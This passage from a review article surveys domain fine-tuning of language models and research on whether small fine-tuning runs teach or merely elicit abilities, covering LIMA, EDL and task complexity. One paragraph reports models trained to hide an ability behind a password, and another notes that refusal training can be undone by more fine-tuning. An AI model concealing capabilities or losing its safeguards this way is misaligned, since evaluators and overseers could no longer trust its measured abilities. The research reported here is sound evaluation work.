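Financial training helped one specialist model and hurt the other, but the newer general model beat both. Most of its lead depended on writing out its reasoning before answering, which suggests better general reasoning more than better knowledge of finance.

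The results are closer in a study of the stock market. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the management discussion from 45,964 quarterly company reports and asked them to predict how each share price would move relative to the market. As a group, the five finance specialists did better for the first day the market could react, but they had no reliable advantage for the next day. The best individual results came from general Qwen models. Size may explain some of that, since the largest general model had 32 billion parameters and the largest specialist had 14 billion.

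The same thing happens in medicine. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that medical training improved two models by about 17 and 20 percent over their bases, yet the general model Qwen3-8B had the highest average of the models compared. Specialist models still have an advantage on some work. Warner and colleagues found that the medical model Baichuan-M2 fell just behind a newer general model on questions with checkable answers but stayed ahead on open-ended ones, with a win rate of 0.476 against 0.413.

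A developer can repeat the domain training on each new base model, but they would have to pay for it again, and the newer model may have less left to learn.

### Domain text that comes too late

The timing of domain text may matter as well as the amount. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) argue that an organization with a modest amount of specialist text should mix it into pretraining instead of saving it all for fine-tuning. They work at or with DatologyAI, which sells data curation for model training and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

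They used three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, music in symbolic notation, and mathematical proofs. For each collection, they pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. Some models trained only on general text, while for others the specialist collection supplied between 0.1 and 5 percent of the tokens. At 5 percent, training covered the whole collection about 33 times. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same collection for as many passes as continued to improve its predictions on unseen specialist text, which gave the models pretrained only on general text a fair chance to catch up.

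The general models did not catch up with those that had early mixing. Early mixing lowered the final loss by 2.0 percent on music, 1.5 percent on proofs and 0.8 percent on chemistry. Loss falls slowly as training grows, so a small difference can represent a lot of training. On music, a model with early mixing needed only about 114 billion tokens of pretraining to match the final result of a general model pretrained on 200 billion. Early mixing also raised multiple-choice test scores by up to six percentage points in mathematics and four in music theory.

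Baek and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to overfitting, in which a model learns the exact wording of its training text rather than patterns that apply elsewhere. When a model trained only on the specialist collection, its predictions on new text from the field began to get worse after about five passes. The general text mixed in during pretraining seems to have limited this effect, so the model could benefit from many more repetitions. Adding general text during fine-tuning also helped, but even when it made up 20 percent of the mix, models first trained on the collection during fine-tuning still performed worse.

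In the paper, a small model with early mixing beat one three times its size on proofs, but it closed only 81 percent of the gap on music and 23 percent on chemistry. Both models had the same 200 billion tokens of pretraining. An organization would normally fine-tune a released model pretrained on trillions of tokens, which would be much harder to beat.

Early mixing can also backfire when there is very little specialist text. Thirty million tokens of music worked better when introduced in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining, but three million were repeated too much even then. A run on tens of billions of new tokens needs few repetitions, so overfitting should be less of a problem. Baek and colleagues did not test collections that large, and their results may not explain why a run of Minerva's size would fall short.

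### What predicts a gain

A domain run can add more when the base model knows little about the field. Baek and colleagues tested a version of this idea with small models learning to translate English into Japanese. When they reduced the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the benefit of including translations early rose from about 2 percent to 5 percent.

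Smaller models also tend to know less, and they often gain more from medical training. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma beat its base model in most specialties, while the 27-billion-parameter version had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) found that medical training followed by merging with a general chat model helped 7-billion-parameter models and harmed a 24-billion-parameter one. The merging method may have caused some of the harm.

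If a domain run works by supplying missing knowledge, it should help less when the model is given the relevant documents. *MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models draw conclusions from groups of medical studies. MedGemma did better than Gemma when both relied on memory, but not significantly better when both had source material in the prompt.

The training text also has to resemble the work the model will do. In a study by Jeong and colleagues, training on medical articles helped models a little with knowledge questions but hardly at all with hospital notes, which are full of abbreviations and grammatical errors. In finance, He and colleagues found that training on question answering and similar tasks did not make models better at spotting errors, while training on error detection itself improved Qwen3-14B's score by 10.7 percent. A close match between training and test makes a gain more likely,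 but it also makes the gain weaker evidence that the model has learned the field as a whole.

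## Why can a few hundred examples change a model so much?

A few hundred examples can turn a base model into a usable assistant, even though billions of tokens of medical text have sometimes changed a model's scores very little. The common explanation is that fine-tuning on a small dataset mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Given the question "How do I poach an egg?", a base model may continue with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. But its training data also includes many recipes. A few examples in which an answer follows each question can make a recipe the more probable continuation, without teaching the model anything new about cooking eggs.

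Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (training a model to respond in the way its users want) only shows it which formats to use with people. If so, they argued, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

### A thousand examples

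Zhou and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa, with exactly 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a research collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the researchers tried to give all the answers the manner of a helpful assistant. The whole set came to about 750,000 tokens, and training lasted up to 15 passes. By the rule of six, that is about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or three GPU-hours and $9 at the H100 speed and price used earlier. (Full fine-tuning of a model that size would still need at least 13 H100s for memory.)

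Crowd workers then compared the model, called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. For each prompt, they saw two answers and chose the better one or called it a tie. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good 65 percent of the time against OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58 percent against Google's Bard, 46 percent against Anthropic's Claude and 43 percent against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57 percent of cases. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same LLaMa model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

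In a separate test, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMa gave no better answers when trained on 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples. ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 6, and filtering the examples for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. The filters kept highly rated answers and removed those that were very short, written in the first person or full of references to other posts. If the model had been learning facts from the examples, sixteen times as many should have helped.

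LIMA's original 1,000 training examples each consisted of one question and one answer. In ten longer test conversations, the model failed on 15 of 42 replies. The researchers then added 30 longer conversations to the training set and retrained the base model, and the new version failed on one of 46 replies. Thirty conversations can show a model that it should keep track of earlier messages, but they are too few to teach it how to do so whatever the subject.

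The test was likely to favour the hypothesis, though. Most of the prompts were everyday requests for advice, stories or explanations, and people comparing two such answers may reward a pleasant manner as much as knowledge. The research team also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and it acknowledges contact between the people who wrote the training prompts and those who wrote the test. LIMA is good evidence that a small training set can make a model's existing knowledge accessible. It is weaker evidence about whether a different or larger set could add abilities, and the hypothesis doesn't clearly distinguish a format from an ability.

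The examples may not need careful selection. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues took the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard instruction sets. Models trained on them could consistently outperform models trained on carefully selected examples like LIMA's when GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 judged the answers. AI judges may favour long answers, so some of the advantage could come from the judging.

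### A hundred parameters

LIMA's training set was small, but its training could change all 65 billion weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) instead trained only a few randomly chosen parameters and measured how much this closed the gap between the base model and a fully fine-tuned version. Training between 10 and 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent. An S-shaped curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed, and the pattern held across tasks, model families and sizes. By comparison, a rank-16 LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 44 million parameters.

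This is stronger evidence than LIMA's because it limits what the training could have added. Whatever the examples contained, the tuned model differs from the base model only in the values of those parameters. At two bytes each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three sentences of plain text. That leaves very little room for a new skill, but plenty for a signal to use one the model already has. The researchers also picked the parameters at random, so the signal doesn't seem to depend on changing particular ones.

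However, the best result with so few parameters closed half the gap, and some tasks may need more parameters. Part of any gap may also come from how the answers are formatted, as it did with many of the medical models. A useful procedure can sometimes be very short, so a small number of bytes makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that fine-tuning taught the model something new. *Bits That Count* (2026) also reports that a few bits of information in a single example can unlock much of a model's maximum performance, and it proposes a formal measure for distinguishing teaching a new ability from unlocking an existing one.

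### Twenty-nine reasoning traces

A few dozen examples can even improve a large model's reasoning, which looks more like a skill it would have to learn than following instructions politely does. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse.

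All three models trained on the same kind of traces, but only the largest gained much. The difference probably lies in what the models could do beforehand. If 29 traces contained enough information to teach reasoning, the smaller models should have learned some too, especially since they had more to learn. The smaller models did get better at predicting unseen traces, so they had apparently learned to write text that looked like R1's reasoning without getting better at solving the problems.

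A larger model also has more weights to train, which might let it learn more from the same examples. To test this, the researchers trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the 32-billion-parameter model. The adapter has roughly 10 million trainable parameters, which is 0.03 percent of the model's total and far fewer than the 1.5 billion weights of the smallest model. The large model still improved substantially, so having more trainable weights can't explain the result.

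Alternatively, large models may need fewer examples to learn something new because they already have more of the component skills and only need to combine them. Eliciting an ability is then hard to distinguish from teaching one, and the researchers claim only that reasoning may be "partially latent" in larger models. They also started with an Instruct model, which Alibaba had already fine-tuned, so some of the hidden ability may have come from that fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

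*The Valley of Code Reasoning* (2025) examines distillation, in which a smaller model trains on the output of a stronger one. On programming problems, it made no difference to the result whether the stronger model's solutions were correct. This is further evidence that the smaller model only needed a prompt to reason at length before answering, since a model learning to program from the solutions would presumably do worse if many of them were wrong. But a wrong solution can still contain many correct steps, and the smaller model may have learned from those.

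### A wrapper around old abilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), Jain, Kirk and colleagues argue that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's existing ability intact and adds a small computation on top, which they call a wrapper. If the base model computes f(x) from an input x, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper.

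Nobody has a full list of what a commercial language model can do, so Jain and colleagues worked mainly with small models and artificial tasks. They trained one model to count how often certain letters, such as *a*, appear in a string. Then they fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could either learn to count *b* or keep counting *a* and add one. When it had little or no earlier practice with *b*, it counted *a* and added one, and it did badly on strings that didn't fit this pattern.

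The researchers checked in several ways whether the model could still count *a*:

- They removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the individual units of the network. The model could then count *a* well again, while its score on the new task fell.
- They trained a simple readout on the model's intermediate results, and it could still recover the number of *a*s.
- They fine-tuned the model in reverse, on the original task. It recovered fully in about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* from the start needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, and managed it only with larger changes to the weights at each step. When the original model had had plenty of practice with both letters, it needed only 100 to 1,000.

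The researchers found the same pattern in small models that write children's stories. After pretraining the models on stories that included plot twists, they fine-tuned them to leave twists out. Two of the fine-tuned versions then wrote twists in only 12 percent of their stories, the same share as a comparison model pretrained on stories without twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the two versions included them in 44 and 56 percent of their stories, and the comparison model in 31 percent. After 300 steps, the shares were 81 and 69 percent for the two versions and 44 percent for the comparison model. These percentages probably come from small samples, since some other percentages in the same experiment rise and fall between checks.

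According to the wrapper account, a few examples can be enough when the model already computes something useful, because adjusting how it uses the result takes a smaller change to the weights than building a new ability. The account also implies that a little more training can undo the adjustment, which is a concern when the wrapper makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

Even in these experiments, fine-tuning could do more than add a wrapper. Jain and colleagues used step sizes 10 or 100 times smaller than in pretraining, as is common for fine-tuning. With the larger step size and examples that did not always allow the shortcut, the model learned to count *b*. All of their models were far smaller than the ones people normally fine-tune.

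### Which layers change

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and we might expect a wrapper to sit near the end, where the model turns its results into words. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in models of ordinary size by comparing base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

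The two versions of the largest OLMo 2 represented text in almost the same way through the first 56 layers, with a similarity score above 0.98, where 1 means the same structure. The score fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the weights they tracked changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

Training only the last layers worked badly, even though the change from fine-tuning looks like a wrapper near the output. The researchers placed LoRA adapters of about the same total size on different fifths of the model's layers and tested the models on GSM8K, a set of word problems that Google also used for Minerva. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5 percent with the adapter on the last fifth and 19 percent with an adapter on every layer. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 28 percent with an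 adapter on every layer and 37.5 percent with one on only a middle section.

So the layers that change most are not the ones where a change helps most. For mathematics, at least, fine-tuning seems to do more than adjust the final wording. It may have to alter the middle of the computation, perhaps where the model selects a method, and small changes there could matter more than large ones at the end. Zhao, Gong and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions. In their example from the 13-billion-parameter model, scores on a broad knowledge test moved by at most 0.3 percentage points. This change is too small to show which layers matter, but it is consistent with fine-tuning leaving most of a model's knowledge intact.

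### What small runs deliver in practice

In applied work, small fine-tuning runs are very good at changing the form of an answer. In *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 270 questions and answers from a university engineering course. They had rewritten every answer under the same three headings: Solution, Method and Teaching Points. They trained for five passes over a dataset of at most 550,000 tokens, which would take about five minutes on an H100 for the larger model.

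Before fine-tuning, the larger model included the Solution heading in 9 percent of its answers to 54 new questions and the Method heading in 17 percent. After fine-tuning, it included both in every answer, even with the smallest adapter. Its wording also moved closer to the course's own answers, with its score on ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much of the word sequence two texts share, rising from about 0.32 to 0.41.

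None of these measures tests whether the mathematics is correct. Lu and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model may write a derivation that looks complete and follows the right format but contains an algebra mistake. They did not count such mistakes before or after training, so the study can't show whether the models became better or worse at control theory.

They also did not test a prompt that spelled out the format. In their standard instructions, they asked for teaching points at the end, and the larger model already supplied that heading 56 percent of the time. They apparently did not ask for the other two headings, which the models rarely used before fine-tuning. Much of what the 270 examples added may therefore have been a convention that a sentence or two in the prompt could have conveyed. Fine-tuning still helps because the model then follows the convention without being told each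 time.

A study of financial news used far more examples, but it had a harder task and also checked whether training damaged the model's other abilities. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B on 200,000 headlines, which a larger Qwen model had labeled with one of 35 kinds of event. The table compares the base model with the range of average scores for the five best settings.

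| Measure | Base model, percent | After fine-tuning, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines: correct written label | 77.3 | 80.0–80.7 |
| Headlines: correct label ranked most probable | 52.6 | 79.9–84.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.2 | 62.5–62.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52.7 | 53.0–54.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 84.3 | 84.3–84.8 |

The same training raised the model's score by about three points on one headline measure and about 30 on the other. In the first, the model writes its answer and a program reads the label. In the second, the program calculates the probability of each of the 35 labels and checks whether the correct one ranks first. The base model often wrote the correct label even when that label did not rank first, so most of the 30-point gain reflects better use of what the model could already do.

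General abilities hardly changed, but Ashkboos and colleagues chose the five settings from a search of 432 training runs because they beat the base model on every test, including the three general ones. Their results therefore show that a LoRA run can improve a model on one task without harming it elsewhere, but not that a typical run will. Scores on GPQA, which has only 198 questions, also varied by several points when the researchers retested the same base model.

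### When eliciting fails

Whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has can depend on how the examples are laid out, as chess shows. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 both as a chat model and as an "instruct" model that continues a text. Given the record of a game, the instruct model suggested an illegal move 0.1 percent of the time as white and 0.25 percent as black. The chat model's rate ranged from about 5 percent to more than 25 percent, depending on the prompt.

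Chapman (2024), in *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities*, fine-tuned the chat model to choose good moves, with the game so far given either as a single block of standard chess notation or as separate chat messages, one per move, alternating between the user and the assistant. A human player would hardly notice the difference, but the models trained on single blocks made clearly fewer illegal moves and tended to play better.

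Although the five models trained on single blocks started with different prompts, they agreed on their moves more often than any of the others. They seem to have reached the same underlying ability, which the models trained on separate messages did not reach. None of the fine-tuned models made legal moves as reliably as the instruct model. Chapman concludes that either the chat format or OpenAI's chat training limited them all.

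A commenter on the post was not convinced that this is a general problem. More training might have closed the gap, and chess could be a special case because GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge number of games in standard notation. The chat and instruct models also differed, so the chat version may have lost some of its skill.

Later tests on GPT-4o, a newer chat model, make it more likely that the format was keeping the model from using an ability it had. Willison (2024) describes how the blogger Dynomight improved GPT-4o's chess by adding three examples of positions and valid moves to the prompt. Dynomight also had the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next, which put the game back into one continuous record. GPT-4o then played almost as well as the GPT-3.5 instruct model. Since no weights had changed, GPT-4o must have had most of that skill already.

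Researchers can be sure a model has an ability if they hide it there themselves. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained models to conceal an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked, so anyone relying on prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

The chess results suggest that fine-tuning can mislead in the same way. A successful small run shows that the model can reach the ability with little help, but a failed run may mean either that the ability is missing or that the examples were too few or had the wrong layout. The smaller Qwen models' poor results, for instance, show that 29 traces did not teach them to reason, but a different set of examples might have brought out more.

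## How can teaching be told apart from eliciting?

A higher score after fine-tuning may come from a new ability or only from familiarity with the test. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave base models some practice before comparing them with their fine-tuned versions, to find out how much familiarity matters.

The experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's mathematics model, and a range of versions fine-tuned for reasoning. Training began with reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer. The model then attempted each of the test's own problems many times without the official answers, and was rewarded for whichever final answer came up most often. Every model received this same training, including those already fine-tuned.

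According to their original papers, the fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. After practice, the gap almost disappeared. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had trained on the output of a much stronger model and kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel think that learning from a strong model may have added some real reasoning ability.

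Part of the original gap may come from differences in how each paper ran its tests. The base model also practised on the test questions, but that does not seem to explain its improvement, because the scores were nearly the same when the researchers trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The practice might have taught the base model something new, but it supplied only one correct answer from outside, so most of the gain must have come from the model's own attempts.

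This method needs a long round of extra training, and its result is still a score. Researchers have since proposed two ways to measure the information involved. One counts the bits a model takes from its training data, and the other counts the bits someone has to add to a model for it to reach a given score.

### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a model's predictions can be used to encode the correct answers. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, the best code based on its predictions needs −log₂ p bits to transmit that answer. An answer with a probability of one half takes one bit and an answer with a probability of one eighth takes three, so fewer bits are needed when the model is more confident in the correct answer.

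Suppose Alice has a set of questions and their answers (labels), and Bob has only the questions. Both have the same base model and training program. Alice sends Bob the first label, encoded using the base model. They both train their copies on it, then she sends the second label, encoded using the updated model, and so on. Afterwards, Bob can train on the labels as many more times as he likes without receiving anything else, and he ends up with the same trained model as Alice.

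The length of Alice's whole message measures how much the labels surprised the model as it learned. Some of that surprise is noise that no training could remove. To estimate this part, Donoway and colleagues measure how many bits per label the final model needs on new examples from the same source. They subtract that cost and call the remainder the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

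Here n is the number of labels, ℓ₁ is the loss in bits on the first label, ℓ₂ is the loss on the second after training on the first, and L is the final model's average loss per label on new examples. A trainer can calculate all of this from the losses recorded during the first pass through the data and one test at the end.

In an invented example, a model trains on 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Sending them in sequence takes 300 bits, and the final model would need 100 bits for 1,000 new labels, so the EDL is the difference, 200 bits. A second model already has the ability and needs only a hint about when to use it. Sending its labels in sequence takes 110 bits, and its final model would need 100 bits for new ones, so the EDL is 10 bits.

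The two models could have identical scores before and after training. Suppose both start at one bit per label, the rate for guessing, and end at 0.1 bits per label. If the first model guesses for 222 labels before it improves, its message takes about 222 bits for those labels and 78 for the rest, or 300 in total. If the second improves after 11 labels, its message takes about 11 + 99 = 110 bits. EDL reflects this difference in how much evidence each model needed, which a comparison of scores would miss.

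### Some simple cases

Random labels are a useful check on the measure. If the labels come from coin flips, each one takes about one bit to encode in sequence, and each new one still takes one bit after training, so the EDL is zero. The model may memorize every training label on later passes, but that does not help it predict new coin flips. It may even become overconfident and predict them less well, in which case the EDL is negative.

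A single example can be enough if the model only has to choose between things it can already do. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "A simple addition problem" are all reasonable answers. One example shows which kind of answer the trainer wants. If a model assigns equal probability to eight rules and each predicts a different answer, encoding the correct answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and that answer identifies the rule. The EDL is then 3 bits, however complicated the rule is, because the model already had it.

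Donoway and colleagues also argue that a yes-or-no label can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule. This is possible when the label is surprising. If only one of the eight rules predicts "yes" and the answer is "yes", the label rules out the other seven and so provides 3 bits. Most labels would be less informative, and a yes-or-no label can't provide more than one bit on average. This limit matters less for language models, whose training answers usually run to many tokens.

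Learning many separate things produces a different pattern. Suppose a model has to learn the past tenses of 100 irregular verbs, and each training example shows one verb chosen at random. After ten examples, the final model still does badly on most verbs, so it has gained little that helps with new questions. As more examples cover more of the verbs, the gain per example rises. Eventually most examples repeat verbs that the model knows, and the gain per example falls. In the formula that Donoway and colleagues derive for K separate items, each saving Δ bits per question once learned, this comes out as

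EDL per example ≈ (KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

With 100 verbs and a saving of one bit, EDL per example is about 0.05 bits for a set of 10 examples, 0.30 bits for 180 and 0.10 bits for 1,000, with the peak at about 1.8 examples per verb. An elicited ability has no such peak. If the model needs 10 bits in all to recognize what to do, EDL per example only falls as the set grows, because the same 10 bits are spread over more examples.

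A model that has to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12" picks up the phrase within a few examples, and this early gain may look like elicitation even when the model can't yet do the arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

### Testing the measure on language models

*Bits That Count* reports experiments on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. According to the summary by Donoway and colleagues, the models included Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter TinyStories model.

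The experiments showed the two patterns expected from the simple cases. When a model already had the ability, EDL per token fell steadily as the training set grew. When it had to learn the ability, EDL per token rose at first. Elicitation also took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Shuffling the labels reduced EDL to nearly zero, so EDL did not simply reflect the amount of training.

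These patterns are of little use unless researchers can check which tasks a model already knew, so the strongest experiment controlled that knowledge. The researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, then measured how much information it needed for a related target task. The earlier training changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation and reduced the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the experiment changed what the model knew beforehand, it is much better evidence than a comparison of two different tasks, which could differ in difficulty for many other reasons.

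Multiplication is a narrow skill with clear right answers, but most abilities people care about combine several skills and kinds of knowledge. A model asked to diagnose a disease may know the symptoms, lack some recent findings and be unfamiliar with the question's format. A single curve for the whole task would mix the effects of all three.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests that its S-shaped curve for the number of trained parameters could also help tell elicitation from teaching. The curve fitted reasoning models too, and it still held when models had more computing time to answer.

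### Task complexity

EDL describes a particular training run. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask instead how short a program could be and still do the task. They build on Kolmogorov complexity, a standard idea in computer science, which measures the information in a text by the length of the shortest program that prints it. For a task T and a target score s, they define two quantities:

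- C(T, s) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least s on the task.
- C(T, s | M) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use the weights of a model M.

The difference between C(T, s) and C(T, s | M) is the amount of information that M contains about performing task T at score s. A program that solves school mathematics problems without a pretrained model would presumably have to be very long, since it must handle English as well as arithmetic. If a short program is enough when given the model, most of the necessary information must be in the model. This version of the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have a high C(T, s) and a low C(T, s | M).

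Nobody can calculate the shortest possible program in general, so the researchers looked for short ones that worked. They counted the length of a Python script and any data it carried, but treated Python and its public libraries as free. They built programs from three kinds of material:

- a compressed prompt, with or without an explanation of the task;
- compressed training examples, which the program uses to fine-tune the model before it answers;
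- the finished weights of a LoRA adapter or of the whole model.

A program that carries training examples works much like Alice's message to Bob. The model compresses each batch before training on it, and the program decompresses the batches in the same order. But the count includes the questions as well as the labels, with nothing subtracted for noise.

Prompts tended to give the best results among the shortest programs, training examples did best at medium lengths, and adapters did best among the longest. Task complexity puts all three approaches on one scale, where previously they had served as separate arguments for the hypothesis. LIMA, for instance, argued from the amount of data, using a thousand examples.

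On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent with an empty prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2 percent. Much of that program was ordinary code, since the version with the empty prompt already took 2,952 bits. The improvement therefore required only about 1,400 more bits, or 176 bytes. The best result, 78.4 percent, took about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes.

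Translation from English to French showed a similar early jump. A program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. A program that small seems unlikely to have taught the model French, so the gain is strong evidence that the model could already translate.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not estimate C(T, s) itself, because they had no good way to search for short programs that work without a pretrained model. But they also ran the same methods on models with random weights. The best GSM8K score for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 was 1.1 percent with random weights and 67.6 percent with pretrained weights. The methods used the same training data in both cases, so pretraining must account for the difference.

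### What post-training changes

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, together called post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. The GSM8K score of the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept improving until the program reached about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. For the post-trained models, making the program longer than about 10⁴ bits had little effect. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach.

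The larger figure, roughly the size of all SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, is probably far too high. The researchers estimate that the training problems compress to about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that contained those problems and repeated the training with the same settings should produce the same weights, and it would be more than a thousand times smaller. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 levelled off at 5 × 10⁶ bits. Even with these lower figures, post-training shortened the program by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

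It is less clear that post-training only brought out what the models had learned earlier. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included GSM8K training material, so the models had trained for this test. The researchers also plotted results for translation and e-SNLI, a reasoning test, to separate out this effect, but they drew no separate conclusion from those results.

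SmolLM3's best score also rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent. None of the programs that the researchers tried, including full fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems, brought the pretrained version close to the higher score. The developers had trained SmolLM3 on another 3.2 trillion tokens after the pretrained version in this comparison, and then on 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data. A low task complexity after all this training shows that the information is in the model, but not at which stage the model acquired it.

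### Scores that keep rising

The most direct challenge to the superficial alignment hypothesis came from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. If the hypothesis were true, they argued, a small number of examples should bring a model to its best score. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples and found that scores in mathematics, programming and other tasks kept rising. The results fitted a power law,

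P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. Under this rule, doubling the number of examples always multiplies the score by the same amount. If b were 5, for instance, each doubling would raise the score by about 15 percent. The rule can't hold indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100 percent.

They also fine-tuned two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 1,000 examples each, one on general conversations from LIMA and the other on GSM8K math problems. The LIMA version answered 14.7 percent of GSM8K test questions correctly, and the GSM8K version answered 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same questions, it rated the LIMA version's better 84.4 percent of the time and the GSM8K version's better 0.24 percent of the time. This strengthens the doubts about the preference tests used to judge LIMA.

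Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes of models trained on different amounts of data. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling. The team also reports that total mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning mistakes than with formatting mistakes. For mathematics that difference was slight (an r² of 0.98 against 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match), and each figure comes from only four versions of the model, so the early levelling off of formatting mistakes is better evidence.

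So the later examples improved more than style. They may still have made an existing ability more reliable instead of teaching a new one. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models may "learn to apply it effectively". Wang and Heckel's experiment makes that explanation more plausible, because practice with almost no outside answers closed most of a large gap in reasoning scores.

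Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis is incomplete without a target score, because a model may need very little information to reach a good score but a great deal to reach an excellent one. Their Olmo3 results fit this well. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.2 percent with the first 4,358 bits, but the next 6.2 points required about 275 times as many bits, and even the largest programs did not improve much on that.

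This reply removes the contradiction but somewhat weakens the hypothesis. Almost any task looks superficial if the target score is low enough, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say what score or program length would qualify a task as superficial. Near the top of the curve, their results are consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that small amounts of information stop being enough. A graph of score against program length is therefore more useful than a yes-or-no verdict, because it shows how much longer the program must be for each further point.

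*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), an earlier attempt at a precise definition, counts as superficial only what a change to the output layer can recover. By that standard, it found fine-tuning partly superficial, but a gap remained on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer and got neither short programs nor high scores. Zhao, Gong and colleagues also got poor results from training only the last layers, so failing to recover an ability this way is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

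### How far the measures can be trusted

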